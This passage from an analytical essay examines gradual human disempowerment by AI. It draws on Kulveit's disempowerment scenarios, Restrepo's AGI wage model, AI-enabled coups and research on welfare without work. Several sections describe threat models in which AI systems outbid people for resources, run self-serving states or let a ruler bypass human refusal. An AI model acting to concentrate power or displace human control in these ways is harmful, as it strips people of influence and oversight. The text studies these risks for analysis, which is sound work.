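Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder "relative" and a more extreme "absolute" disempowerment in culture and the state as well as in the economy:

| | "Relative disempowerment" | "Absolute disempowerment" |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People stay prosperous, but AI systems command a growing share of resources and decisions | People struggle to meet basic needs and can't take part meaningfully in economic decisions |
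| **Culture** | Human culture flourishes at the margins, while AI produces and selects most of what people see | People no longer understand or benefit from culture, which may manipulate them |
| **States** | Services improve and elections continue, but citizens have less and less effect on government | The state serves itself, its laws are incomprehensible, and people struggle to keep basic autonomy and dignity |

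Labour's share of national income would tend towards zero, though people could still prosper from investments or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards its own ends.

The "absolute" version is mainly about needs. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as in the auction for the field, or the economy might stop maintaining supply chains that people depend on. Food could then be unaffordable while entertainment was abundant. The loss of welfare is what makes this version extreme, though it would usually bring a loss of influence too, since a person who can't afford food can't afford much else. Only one of the proposed mechanisms, markets becoming too fast and complex for people to take part in, is directly a loss of influence.

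For culture, they compare the milder version to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art and have strengthened connections between tribes, yet their cultures are marginal within modern states. Their absolute capacity has grown while their relative influence has stayed low. In the extreme version, culture might change too fast for people to follow, which would cost them influence. People might also become captives of ideologies that can survive without human followers, or of entertainment that overrides their judgement, which would cost them agency, autonomy and welfare.

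The labels fit least well for states. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment, even though AI-run security services can prevent any serious protest before it starts. If a thousand marchers could once have changed a policy and now can't, they have lost influence in absolute terms, however good the public services are. The extreme version mostly adds a loss of freedom, under a state that treats people as threats or inconveniences and human decisions as a security risk.

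Their terms work more like "relative poverty" and "absolute poverty", where absolute poverty means falling below a basic standard of living. This is a reasonable way to separate mild cases from terrible ones, but a reader who takes "relative disempowerment" to mean only a smaller share of influence could wrongly conclude that people in the mild cases can still do everything they could before.

The distinction also affects what researchers measure. Several of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose are shares, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular content that humans create. These help track how far AI has spread, but they can change without any change in what people can do. If the town council makes 40 decisions a year and the AI system starts adjusting the irrigation pumps 500,000 times a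 year, the council's share of all decisions falls below 0.01%, though it may still settle the same 40 questions.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting only major decisions in companies. Doing the same here would leave out the pumps, and the council would get a perfect score for voting on all 40 major decisions even if its votes had no influence. Another of their indicators, how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, is closer to an absolute measure. It is much harder to collect, because someone has to find out what would have happened if people had voted differently.

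## Can people be well paid and still not be needed?

Even if labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people might still earn good wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy in which machines can do all valuable work and people earn more on average than before. Yet he writes that if half the people in that economy stopped working, "we would not be missed", whereas today the economy would collapse.

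### How machines take over the essential work

The model assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit. Compute means computing power plus the energy machines need for physical jobs. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, though some jobs may need an enormous amount. Restrepo even includes therapy in this work, on the view that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

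He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can keep growing only if people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics may be supplementary.

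In the long run, machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI grew all the town's crops and people drove all the lorries. As compute increased, the harvest would keep doubling while the number of drivers stayed the same, and crops would pile up at the farm gate. Eventually, delivering one more lorry-load would be so valuable that someone would use compute to automate driving, however much it took. The town's potter is safer because the economy can grow without more pots, so their price need never rise far enough to justify using compute to make them.

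Restrepo argues that this is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which says that trading partners gain by specialising in what they do relatively best. The theory doesn't require both partners to specialise, so it doesn't guarantee that people will keep at least one essential job to themselves. When a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country may make both goods, because the tiny one can't supply enough of either. Similarly, people can still drive lorries, but alongside machines that do the same job.

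### Why wages stop at the price of compute

Before AGI, people and machines need each other, and a lorry without a driver delivers nothing. When machines can do all the bottleneck work, what people contribute is simply added to what machines contribute. Suppose a machine needs 10 units of compute to do a farmhand's daily work, and one more unit of compute adds 5 to output wherever the economy uses it. A farmhand who turns up for work frees 10 units for other jobs, so she adds 50. With 1,000 workers like her,

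output = 5 × (machine compute + 10 × 1,000)

In a competitive market, employers pay the potter the 50 that she adds. If she asked for 60, they would rent the compute instead. She keeps her job because she earns less than it would cost to automate it.

Wages therefore don't grow with the economy. If machine compute rises from 10,000 units to 1 million, daily output rises from 100,000 to 5.05 million, but each worker still earns 50.

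Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If 1% of the workforce moved into a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce what they used to earn, because his model starts from an economy without compute, where wages make up all of output. The economy outside the zone would lose what they earn now. If they earned less now than before, the move would therefore raise total output. But the model assumes that markets already maximize output, so total wages must be at least as high as they were.

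The argument is about the total, so some people could still lose. A surveyor with scarce skills may earn far more than the compute cost of replacing her, then lose that premium abruptly once machines can do all her tasks. Restrepo expects sudden drops like this if progress depends on new algorithms. Pay would adjust more smoothly if machines could already do the work but compute was still too expensive.

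Wages stay flat in the simplest version of the model. In another version, AI also does research, which makes both compute and people more productive. Restrepo's formulas then imply that wages rise without limit, though more slowly than output. With one setting for how quickly discoveries get harder, wages grow at the same rate as compute and output grows at twice that rate, so labour's share still tends to zero.

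Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls when AI is only a partial substitute for people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI has both effects if the elasticity of substitution between AI and people, a measure of how easily employers can swap one for the other, is between 1 and about 3.

### How small labour's share could get

Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, labour's share of income can't exceed

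human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the amount that machines would need to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo gives a rough idea of its size from estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people supply 8 × 10²⁵.

| Machine compute, in operations a second | Most that labour's share could be | Wage |
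|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% | Unchanged |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | About 1% | Unchanged |
| 10⁵⁴ | Less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth | Unchanged |

The last row uses an estimate that Restrepo cites of how much compute might eventually exist, against about 10²¹ today. If a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, the first two rows need a hundred times as much machine compute, but the share still tends to zero. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but Restrepo means one brain.)

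These figures describe the limit the model approaches as compute grows forever. They aren't a forecast, and Restrepo gives no dates. Nearer-term models produce much smaller changes. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the US labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, so people would still do most of the physical work.

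### What a strike would cost

A strike tests how much the economy needs workers more directly than labour's share of income, the measure people often use. The table compares Restrepo's additive economy with a Cobb-Douglas economy, a textbook model in which labour's share is constant and output falls to zero without labour. With a 60% labour share, output in the Cobb-Douglas economy is proportional to labour to the power of 0.6, so if a tenth of the workers leave, output falls to 0.9^0.6, or 93.9%, of its former level.

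| Economy | Labour's share | Output lost if a tenth stop work | If half stop | If everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cobb-Douglas** | 60% | 6.1% | 34% | 100% |
| **Additive** | 60% | 6% | 30% | 60% |
| **Cobb-Douglas** | 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 100% |
| **Additive** | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

In both economies, labour's share of income is a good guide to how much output a small strike would lose, because competitive wages reflect the effect of slightly more or less labour. It predicts the losses from a general strike poorly. A 1% share could mean that the economy barely needs people or that it can't run without them, depending on whether something else can do their work.

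Even a 1% loss of output overstates the workers' relevance, which depends on how much *others* would lose. In the earlier example with 1 million units of machine compute, workers receive 50,000 of the 5.05 million and the owners of compute receive 5 million. If all the workers strike, they lose their wages and output falls to 5 million, but the owners still receive 5 million. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, by contrast, a strike by a tenth of the workers cuts the owners' income by 6.1%, which gives them a reason to negotiate.

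All these figures apply only once the economy has had time to adjust. If it takes a week to reassign machines to the town's pumps, the pump operators have considerable leverage for that week, however low their wages. An employer who expected a strike could remove that leverage by keeping spare machines ready.

### Where people might still be needed

In *Discussion*, their conference response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace people in everything. Spectators want to watch human athletes struggle and win, so a perfect machine athlete might not be a substitute. Alex Imas, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, places such goods in the "relational sector", where human involvement is part of what customers pay for.

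Even a mild taste for such goods could keep labour's share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) illustrates this with a formula for satisfaction:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L is the amount of human performance. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and performances only 1. But the more people have of either, the less satisfaction they get from each extra unit, and only machine-made goods become plentiful. If L stays at 1, the formula implies that people spend 9% of their income on performances when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

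The performers in this example earn nearly all the income, but they are hardly needed. If they all retired when K was 10, satisfaction would fall from about 10.6 to 10, a loss of 6%. So labour's share can also greatly overstate how much people would lose if workers withdrew, at least if the formula measures satisfaction fairly.

Forethought nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. One reason is that people might not go to a concert, even with free tickets, if machines offered much better ways to spend the evening. Another is that inventors keep coming up with new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their income on singers. But people today spend very little of their income on singers, because they can also buy cars and phones. The argument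 is plausible, but people have never had machines that could do everything else, so we can't tell from history how much they would then pay for human company.

People might also still be needed to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the cost of human verification as the bottleneck, because unchecked AI agents can produce work that only looks useful. If only people could do the checking, they would be needed however much compute there was. Restrepo's first assumption rules this out, because it counts checking among the jobs that compute can do. The disagreement is therefore about whether the kind of AGI he assumes is possible, which his results don't address.

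Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would gain. Restrepo's guarantee on wages holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or rare earth minerals, workers in the zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for them, as in the auction for the field, and might not be able to produce what they used to. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. A farmhand who owns no land could still be worse off, because that total can rise while wages fall.

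The guarantee also rests on comparing AGI with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that people already work in a partly automated economy, and that moving from there to full automation might not benefit them. Wages have fallen when automation replaced the most expert parts of workers' jobs.

Their remaining doubts are about the supply of compute. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018, and automation can be possible long before it is worth paying for. They cite an estimate that people would stay cheaper than computer vision for decades in many tasks it could already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

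When machine compute might match human compute depends heavily on how fast machine compute grows. By Restrepo's figures, compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, it would take about 44 years to get from 10²¹ operations a second to 8 × 10²⁵. If compute quadrupled every year, it would take about eight years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But OpenAI is only one company, and it plans to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026. Nobody can keep tripling their spending for long.

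### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

People can also be needed for reasons that have little to do with output. An army's pay may be a tiny part of national income, but a general who wants to seize power will fail if the soldiers refuse to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. People would then lose *strategic relevance*, meaning a ruler could do without their cooperation.

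Suppose the town council's chair wanted to cut off the water to a street whose residents had campaigned against her. Ten years ago, she would have needed an engineer to close the valve and a clerk to invent a reason. Either could have refused or told the newspaper. If the AI system closes valves and writes notices on her instructions, she needs neither. The engineer may still have a good salary, but refusing would no longer stop the chair.

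Workers also have less leverage from refusing to pay tax as labour's share of income falls. If a state taxes all income at the same rate, workers can withhold 60% of its revenue when they earn 60% of income, but only 1% when they earn 1%. The state would depend instead on whoever owned the compute for its revenue.

People can have economic relevance without strategic relevance, and vice versa. A ruler with robot soldiers may still need people to bring in the harvest. An economy may need nobody's labour while the law still requires two human officers to approve any use of force. Those officers have strategic relevance for as long as the weapons can't fire without their approval. If a ruler can remove that requirement with a software update, the officers have much less strategic relevance than the law suggests. Rulers who need nobody would not necessarily take away people's rights, since law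 and conscience may also restrain them.

### Owning without being needed

A labour share near zero doesn't determine who is rich. In the earlier example, 1,000 workers each earn 50 a day while compute earns 5 million. If the workers own the compute equally, each also receives 5,000 a day in dividends. If a company in the city owns it, they have only their wages. Owning the compute makes their income 101 times higher, but it doesn't make their labour any more necessary.

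Restrepo suggests redistributing the gains through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Epoch AI estimates that just five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many people own shares in such companies, but Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, estimates that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. The companies that own compute also don't always decide how it's used, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

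A shareholder can command resources without being needed. She can use her dividends to buy a house or pay for a school, and people will do what she pays them to do. But the company's machines would run just as well without her. If she sold her shares or died, the dividends would go to someone else.

An owner who can switch the machines off is in a stronger position, because doing so would hurt everyone who depends on them. Like the residents who can refuse the use of their land, she has relevance through what she owns. But others need only the machines, and would lose nothing if a court gave them to someone else. A skilled worker before AGI had a different kind of protection, because nobody could take her skill and use it without her cooperation. The owner can withhold her machines only while officials and police enforce her title. If AI replaces the officials and police, her property depends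 on whoever commands the AI. Thompson and colleagues raise a related worry, that shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power and stop paying workers what they contribute. Small shareholders could be as exposed as the workers, because they too would have nothing to withhold.

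## Can people live well without being needed or in charge?

People with no bargaining power may still live pleasantly. One of the town's residents used to plan the cooperative's planting, but the AI system does that now, and he lives on the income he gets as a member. He is healthy, sees friends most days and grows dahlias. Nobody except those friends depends on him. He lets his assistant arrange his money, his diet and his holidays, and hasn't made an important decision for years.

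Whether his life goes well for him depends on what welfare is, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows a classification with three groups. Hedonists say welfare consists of pleasure, and desire theorists say it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists name particular goods, such as friendship and knowledge, and many of them say these goods improve a person's life even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them.

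### Pleasure, real and simulated

For a hedonist, a life goes better the more its pleasures outweigh its pains. Jeremy Bentham, who measured both by their duration and intensity, would probably have thought the planner better off, since growing dahlias is more pleasant than arguing about crop rotation. On this view, having no power harms him only if it makes him feel worse. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures were also better in kind, and that people who had experienced both sorts could judge between them. The planner might say that no amount of gardening matches the satisfaction of bringing in a harvest he planned himself. Mill could then agree that he had lost something, but only because he had lost that pleasure.

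In that case, the cooperative could easily give it back to him. It could install a control panel in his kitchen, connect it to nothing, and tell him every autumn that his plan had worked. As long as he never found out, a hedonist would have to count this as a full replacement. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" extends the same deception to a person's whole life. It would give you any experiences you liked until you died, and you wouldn't know you were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them.

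Hedonists reply that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, so someone who believes that planning matters in itself will probably enjoy it more. The belief could then be useful and widespread without being true. If hedonists are right, a person can have no power at all and still be perfectly well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved, and criticises philosophers who dismiss hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine.

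### Wanting to be the one who decides

A desire theorist would call the panel useless, because the planner wanted to plan the planting and the panel only lets him believe that he is doing so. What he has lost therefore depends on exactly what he wants. If he wants good harvests, he has them, but even the best harvest doesn't satisfy a desire to plan it himself.

Exactly what people want matters even more for the town as a whole. If each of the 1,001 residents wants to plan the planting personally, automation disappoints only one more person, because the other 1,000 never got to plan it. But if they all want the residents to settle the planting among themselves, automation takes away something all 1,001 had. Losing collective control would then lower everyone's welfare, including that of people who never went to a meeting.

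People might stop wanting to be needed or in charge, and on the simplest desire theory that would end the loss. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes someone poor, overworked and ill whom religion or propaganda has taught to be content, and denies that this person is doing well. Sen uses the example to argue against treating happiness as the only measure of a good life, but it also tells against counting desires that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. The example is less convincing when applied to the planner, because much of its force comes from the poverty and the illness, and the planner is neither poor nor ill.

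Some theorists count only the desires that a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an orphan who grew up in a monastery chooses to stay because he has no idea what life outside as a cook or a gardener would be like. The theory gives us a reason to doubt that his choice is the best one for him. The same reasoning applies to residents who grew up under the system, have never decided anything important and don't miss it. But in the encyclopedia's version of the theory, people benefit only from getting things they actually want, so a vote wouldn't benefit a young resident until she wanted one.

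Sen also finds it odd to say that we value things because we want them, when we more often want them because we value them. If he is right, the planner wants to plan because he thinks planning is worth doing, so we have to ask whether it is.

### When autonomy is part of a good life

Objective list theorists can say that losing agency is bad for people in itself. Some of them count autonomy, in the sense of living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, as part of welfare, and the psychologist Martin Seligman's list includes accomplishment. If autonomy is part of welfare, nobody can lose all of it and be as well off as possible. This follows from the definition of welfare, so no survey could refute it.

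The limit may be loose, though. If a list gave five goods equal weight, a man who scored 2 out of 10 for autonomy and 9 for each of the others would average 7.6, and would be better off than someone who scored 7 for all five. Only a theorist who thought autonomy was essential to a good life could say that he was living badly. The limit also may not cover collective control at all. The planner's sister has no influence over the farm or the water, but she raises her children as she sees fit and often overrules her assistant. A list that includes only personal autonomy gives no reason to think she has lost welfare, even though the town has lost collective control and nobody needs her labour.

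Critics call such lists elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories avoid this charge by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. But then autonomy would not benefit the planner if he had truly lost interest in it, which brings back the problem of people who adapt.

A resident could also object to losing her power without claiming that the loss made her life worse. Sen's 1985 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat wellbeing and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can absorb the other. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, quotes his account of agency as "the moral power to have a conception of the good", which may or may not include one's own comfort. Meeting an obligation, for example, can leave a person worse off. Suppose a resident spends five years campaigning for more water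 in the river, and loses sleep, savings and two friends over it. If the river recovers, she has achieved her aim even though she is worse off. An assistant that cared only about her welfare would have talked her out of campaigning. The planner may have valued his old job for similar reasons. If he thought he owed it to the town to do that job, losing it took away something he cared about, even if he is now happier.

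### Good days and unsatisfying lives

No population has yet become unnecessary because of AI. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers people who already lack an ordinary job or don't need one, including the unemployed, lottery winners, retirees, Gulf citizens in state jobs and spouses who depend on a partner's income. The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, used their judgement to choose the studies, and preferred those that follow the same people over time or use events such as factory closures.

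Wellbeing surveys measure mood, life satisfaction and a sense of purpose separately. Mood is close to what hedonists care about. Life satisfaction is how people judge their lives by their own standards, so it has more in common with desire theories. Purpose would fit naturally on an objective list of what makes a life good, although a questionnaire can only record whether people feel they have a purpose.

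These measures can give very different results. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in and around Berlin and Magdeburg in 2008. Each person divided the previous day into episodes and rated how strongly they had felt four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions during each one. Net mood is the average pleasant score minus the average unpleasant score, weighted by episode length.

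| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| **Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10** | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| **Net mood over the day** | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| **Share of waking time when the strongest feeling was unpleasant** | 15% | 17% |

The unemployed felt worse than the employed during almost every activity, including meals and television. If the employed had kept their timetables but felt as the unemployed did outside work, their net mood would have fallen by 0.45. But the unemployed also spent their time differently, which raised their net mood by 0.46. For example, they had no working hours, which the employed rated at only 2.7, and they socialised for 102 minutes a day, compared with 53 for the employed. On Sundays, when most of the employed were also free, the employed were in a better mood than the unemployed.

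The unemployed people's households had an average income of €888 a month, compared with €2,974 for the employed people's. Money therefore probably explains part of the gap in life satisfaction, though other studies find a gap even after allowing for income and health. The income difference also makes it more surprising that the two groups' moods were equal. Few of the people Knabe's team approached took part, but *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021) found a similar pattern in a nationally representative British survey. The unemployed were much less satisfied with life and enjoyed most activities less, but had more time for the enjoyable ones.

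Losing a job can do harm that one day's mood doesn't reveal, so a hedonist might be wrong to conclude that the planner, who is far richer than these unemployed people, is doing fine. Chan and colleagues report a Danish study of factory closures, which are a useful test because they take jobs from healthy and sick workers alike. Although Denmark has a strong welfare state, displaced workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later.

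Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from losing the income. The psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that jobs also provide a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a shared purpose, and that people suffer mainly from losing these. David Fryer blamed the lack of money, which stops people from planning their lives. A study of unemployed Australians partly supported both views. Financial strain predicted their wellbeing best, but status, a timetable and shared purpose also predicted it, while company and regular activity did not. A dividend from the cooperative could remove the financial strain without replacing the status, timetable or shared purpose.

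Status depends heavily on what other people expect. In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people passed their country's early retirement age. The new pensioners in the German study may partly have been glad to stop applying for jobs, which the unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg enjoyed less than anything else they did. But they probably also felt less ashamed of not working. Sen, following Adam Smith, says that a decent life includes being able to appear in public without shame, and that what this takes varies from one society to another. In a town where hardly anyone works, being out of work may cause no shame. Similarly, a British study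 found that unemployment did less harm to people whose partners or neighbours were also unemployed.

### Choosing whether to work

Given the choice, most people keep working. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working. The Swedish prizes averaged just under $400,000, which would yield about $16,000 a year at a 4% return, so most of those winners could hardly have retired on them. But in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

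These studies show what winners chose, but not that the choice made them happier. The winners also went back to jobs where they were needed. They might not have gone back if a machine could have done the work and their employer had kept them on out of kindness.

Retirees are the best evidence that people can live well without a job. In large American surveys, more than 90% of them say they are satisfied with their lives. One study followed people into retirement and found that well-being stayed about the same for about 70%, dipped and recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%. It found no pattern of lasting decline, but it included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who fared worst.

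Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they were forced out, and their physical and mental wellbeing is worse than that of people who retired by choice. Chan and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that choice matters, though they don't report its size. The gap remains when researchers allow for health and income. But poor health and layoffs are common reasons for a forced retirement, and a survey question about health may not fully capture the difference between someone who retires to travel and someone who retires because of a bad back. Unhappy retirees may also be more likely to remember their departure as forced. Choice probably matters, but these studies can't show how much.

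Purpose follows a different pattern from satisfaction. On average, people's sense of purpose falls slightly when they retire, but those who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain some. The town's fruit pickers might therefore gain purpose from automation while the planner loses it. Retirement also seems to reduce cognitive ability somewhat, which researchers found by comparing countries whose pension rules push people out of work at different ages. A retiree can thus report a good life while losing some of the ability to run it, and a question about satisfaction wouldn't measure that loss of agency.

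Volunteering seems to protect retirees against several of these losses. The benefits appear at about an hour a week and hardly grow beyond two. They are larger when volunteers feel appreciated, but the volunteers who run the town's library may find it harder to believe that anyone is grateful if everyone knows a machine could run it better.

In one study of mothers, well-being depended mostly on whether their situation matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job did worse than any other group, including those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home. This fits a desire theory well, although unhappy mothers may also be more likely to wish for a different life.

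### Living on someone else's money

A government could create jobs to keep people in work. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report more happiness and life satisfaction than private ones. Chan and colleagues find this encouraging, but note that the public jobs also offered better pay, more security and lighter workloads. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people are content to do work that nobody needs, especially since many of these employees were presumably teachers or nurses, whose work people did need.

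The United States created jobs for young men in the 1930s through the Civilian Conservation Corps. Taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. The men looked after forests and land, so this too is evidence about useful work that the state paid for.

Financially dependent spouses face a risk that measures of current wellbeing can miss. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. Among couples who divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%, largely because many women gave up paid work to raise children. Ten years before the divorce, these women might have reported no problems in a survey. Pettit would say their lives depended on someone's favour, and many of them learned the consequences only when the marriage ended.

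The town's residents are in a similar position if their income depends on whoever owns the machines. But none of these figures compares the happiness of dependent and independent wives. Chan and colleagues cite evidence on distress among husbands, who are more distressed when they depend entirely on their wives than when both earn about the same.

### Lives among people who were still needed

All these people lived in economies that needed workers. The evidence on unemployment may therefore overstate the harm of having no job in the town, where nobody would look down on a neighbour for it. But the evidence on retirement could make life there look better than it would be. Many people see a pension as a reward for decades of work, and the planner can think of his dividend in the same way. A resident of 22 who has never had a job, and never will, has no past work for the dividend to reward.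 The closest evidence to her case is that unemployment in youth may leave especially deep psychological scars, but it comes from young people whose friends were mostly finding work.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an income for everyone would fall well short of what people need, because it replaces wages but not purpose, status or choice. This is plausible, but they argued by analogy from other groups and left out trials of basic income, whose participants could mostly still work. Their evidence also leaves open how much a generous income would help. Factory closures raised depression nearly four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who had stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work.

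There is much less evidence on whether people can live well without being in charge. The measure of choice in these studies is whether a person could choose to leave her own job, which has little to do with collective control. Most of the retirees and lottery winners could also vote, and retirees who disliked a pension cut could help vote out the government that made it. Gulf citizens come closer to living comfortably without much say in how their countries are run. But the studies of them compare public employees with private ones under the same governments, so any effect of having little say would have lowered both groups' scores and would not show up in the difference between them.

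## Can each of the five be lost while the others remain?

Retirees, lottery winners and Gulf citizens may each lack one or two of the five and have most of the rest. More extreme cases show which combinations are possible. Influence and control are always over some outcome, so the table names one for each person.

| | Outcome | Agency | Influence | Control | Relevance | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
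| **Enslaved plantation worker** | The harvest | Partial | Some | Almost none | High | Very low |
| **Hermit** | Life in the nearest village | High | Almost none | None | None | Good, if he likes solitude |
| **Heir living on a trust** | How she spends her days | High | High | High | Almost none | High |
| **Swing voter who follows an AI's advice unread** | The election | High, but unused here | High | None | High | Ordinary |
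| **Owner of AI firms she no longer understands** | What the firms do | High | High | Little | High | High |
| **Resident of a prosperous city run by AI** | How the city is run | High | None | None | None | High |
| **Two-year-old king** | How his ministers govern | Very little | Almost none | None | High | High |
| **Prime minister in constant pain** | Government policy | High | High | High | High | Low |

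The enslaved worker can work out what would serve her, but violence stops her from acting on most of it, so her agency is only partial. Her owner depends on her labour, which makes her highly relevant, and she has some influence over the harvest. Wright (2004) points out in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis* that people always keep some control over how hard they work, and that exploiters have to pay for supervision and surveillance to get more out of them. But she can't decide what the plantation grows or who gets the proceeds.

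The hermit runs his own life, and the villagers would hardly notice if he left. The heir's trustees invest her money and send her an allowance, and she does what she likes with her days. If she died, the allowance would go to a cousin, and few people besides her friends would lose anything. She would score far lower for control if we were rating her control over how the trustees invest.

Suppose both candidates needed the swing voter, and the loser would have won if she had voted the other way. But she copied her assistant's recommendation without reading its reasons, and she had never told it what she cared about. It would have recommended the same candidate whatever she wanted from a government, so the result didn't depend on what she wanted. If the assistant had known her views and based its recommendation on them, she would have had control over the result, even without reading the reasons.

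Few real voters go this far. According to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information in October, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to vote. That is about 3% of adults, and people who want suggestions don't necessarily follow them blindly. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a graphic designer in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with the chatbot. It said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose, and different criteria might well have led him to a different vote.

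The owner of the AI firms can sell or close any of them, which would affect thousands of customers. But she can't get a firm to behave as she wants, because she can't tell whether it has. Chin and colleagues list faults that could leave her in this position, including distorted or out-of-date indicators and mistimed interventions. They also remark that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry however good his harvest is. Wright uses "powers" to mean effective control over a resource, and notes that people can have it without any legal right. The owner has the legal right but little effective control.

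The city's residents are rich and free in private life, but the AI would run the city the same way whatever they did. The king has no idea what his ministers do, but they need him because they govern in his name and would lose their posts if the crown passed to his uncle. The prime minister gets the policies she wants but is miserable.

### Which losses can happen on their own

Relevance, control and welfare can each be lost alone, or nearly alone. The heir lacks only relevance, the owner mainly lacks control, and the prime minister lacks only welfare.

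Agency is harder to isolate, but the infant king comes close to lacking it alone if we consider his life in the nursery rather than his role in government. He cries for milk and gets it, and he would have got a toy if he had wanted one instead. His ministers need him and he is content, so he has the other four with hardly any agency. The example works only because his wants are simple, and he can't control something like a budget because he can't yet have preferences about it.

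Influence can't go missing alone, because control almost always goes with it. It is one of three pairs out of ten that don't separate cleanly:

| Pair | The first without the second | The second without the first |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency and influence** | Only in part: the hermit still influences his own surroundings | The king, if he knocks over a candle |
| **Agency and control** | The owner | The king, in his nursery |
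| **Agency and relevance** | The heir | The king |
| **Agency and welfare** | The prime minister | Depends on the theory of welfare |
| **Influence and control** | The swing voter | Impossible, with one odd exception |
| **Influence and relevance** | The heir | The king |
| **Influence and welfare** | The prime minister | The city resident |
| **Control and relevance** | The heir | The enslaved worker |
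| **Control and welfare** | The prime minister | The city resident |
| **Relevance and welfare** | The enslaved worker | The heir |

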